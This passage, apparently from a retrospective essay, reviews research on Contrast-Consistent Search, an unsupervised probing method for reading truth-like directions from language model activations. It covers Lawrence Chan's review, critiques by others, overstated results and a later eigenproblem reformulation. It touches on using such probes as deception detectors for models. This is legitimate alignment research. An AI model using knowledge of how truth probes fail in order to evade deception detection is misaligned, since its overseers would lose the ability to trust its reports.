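But the list leaves out some of what went wrong. Burns expected confusion between truth and human opinion mainly in future, superhuman models. He did not warn that a meaningless word at the end of a film review could mislead the method on an existing model. He also thought there was a lot of "low-hanging fruit" in improving CCS, but attempts such as VINC-S and Cluster-Norm brought modest or partial gains.

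Chan pointed out that Burns discusses the problem of truth-like features in the essay but not in the paper. The paper's abstract also omits the qualifications to the result with the misleading prefix, which are in a footnote and in the results for individual models.

### Chan's review

Chan's review is the fullest assessment by someone who neither wrote the paper nor was one of its main critics. The review and part of the discussion that followed are in *All of LawrenceC's Comments + Replies*, a collection of what he posted under that name. Chan spent about eight hours on the review, half of them rereading earlier work, and warned that he had done very little linear probing himself. He gave Burns's essay a high rating, but not the highest.

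Chan praised both the result and the attempt. CCS had shown that something like truth is prominent and easy to read with a linear probe on many simple datasets. He thought Burns deserved credit for doing experiments on a question others considered hopeless. He argued that someone should usually try the obvious method even if it seems bound to fail, because the prediction may be wrong and the way the method fails can be informative.

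The failures of CCS led to proofs about its loss function, the "Banana" and Alice tests that later researchers reused, and the discovery that models encode combinations of apparently unrelated features. These results didn't depend on CCS working, and they all came within about a year of the critics' first experiments.

Chan first credited the paper with introducing the idea of discovering knowledge without supervision. After others objected, he changed one passage to say that Burns and colleagues had boosted an existing idea, though he thought it was new to many academics. The correction seems fair, as the 2021 report had already considered checking a reporter's answers for consistency. Burns and colleagues added a working procedure and measurements.

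Chan found the results somewhat overstated. His most specific complaint was about the use of test labels to choose the probe's sign, which is mentioned in a single sentence in the main part of the paper. He thought relying on test labels weakened the paper's repeated statements that the method needs no labels.

Burns was surprised that anyone could classify statements better than chance without labels. Chan pointed out that the scoring rule keeps every classifier from falling below chance, but random guessing would gain only about two points from this, far too little to explain the result. Chan ran no experiments himself. He relied on collaborators and on Roger's random probes in judging that a fairer baseline would lower the headline numbers significantly, but that the results would generally hold up.

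He still supported research on average-case elicitation. He guessed that language models contain no actual truth vector, so simple probes are unlikely to solve the worst case. For ordinary cases, he thought the question was how closely some direction in a model follows the truth. Later experiments with supervised probes support treating this as a matter of degree, since the best probes are nearly perfect on some tests while others fail when the setting changes.

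### How far readers overrated the results

A commenter on the review wrote that many people had "dramatically overrated the empirical results". In the commenter's view, they misunderstood what the researchers had done and why the method worked, and wrongly expected it to work in many other cases. The commenter thought the ideas in the essay were quite good and somewhat original, but had spread much further than they otherwise would have because people thought too highly of the experiments.

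There is evidence for each of the three mistakes. Even Christiano, an expert reader, thought CCS had closed more of the gap to a supervised probe than the reported averages show. The researchers who talked to Emmons credited the consistency loss and rarely the contrast pairs. The DeepMind team expected CCS to work well enough for a deception detector.

Careful people made these mistakes, but the examples come from a small and unusually attentive group, so they do not show how common the mistakes were. The paper may have contributed to the second mistake, since Chan thought its abstract and introduction could give the impression that the consistency loss was responsible for many of the results.

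A reply that appears to be Chan's accepted that people had dramatically overrated the results, but no more than they had overrated other work that "went viral" in the same community. No one in the exchange offered a comparison to support this, so the claim rests on the impressions of people who followed that literature. If it is true, the reception of CCS was less unusual, but people still overrated the results.

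The reply was that misconceptions about CCS seemed to have had a much larger lasting effect, probably because its conceptual ideas had held up. This is plausible, since people who return to a good idea bring the early results with them. But only some of the ideas in Burns's essay have clearly held up. His advice to study problems that resemble future ones has lasted, and his later work follows it. His hope that a model contains only a few truth-like features looks much weaker after the experiments with distractors. His claim that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones remains untested on questions beyond human knowledge, where it matters.

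A later reader of Emmons's critique described a different disappointment. This reader thought 2023 was perhaps the peak of interest in the idea that neural networks represent human concepts in surprisingly simple ways. CCS seemed to also promise that researchers could pick out a concept precisely by writing its properties into a loss function. Emmons's comparison with PCA mainly ended this hope. The reader did not consider the broader idea refuted, and thought a "lazy version" of it had fallen out of favour, one more common in the general mood than among the idea's proponents.

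This account fits the results, since the loss added about two points to PCA's accuracy. It also shows why the caveats in the essay did not prevent disappointment. Burns had warned readers about future models, deception and reliability, but had not questioned the loss, on which this reader's hope depended.

One reader wondered whether shaping the loss might still matter for other kinds of feature. Later tests found that it can matter even for truth, when truth is not the direction along which the activations vary most. In November 2025 Schouten and Bloem rebuilt CCS around this observation. They replaced its two-part loss with an eigenproblem, a standard calculation that returns a set of directions at once, each with a number that researchers can interpret. The calculation needs no random starting weights and extends naturally to several variables. Its accuracy is similar to that of CCS, so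 the gain so far is a clearer account of what the method looks for.
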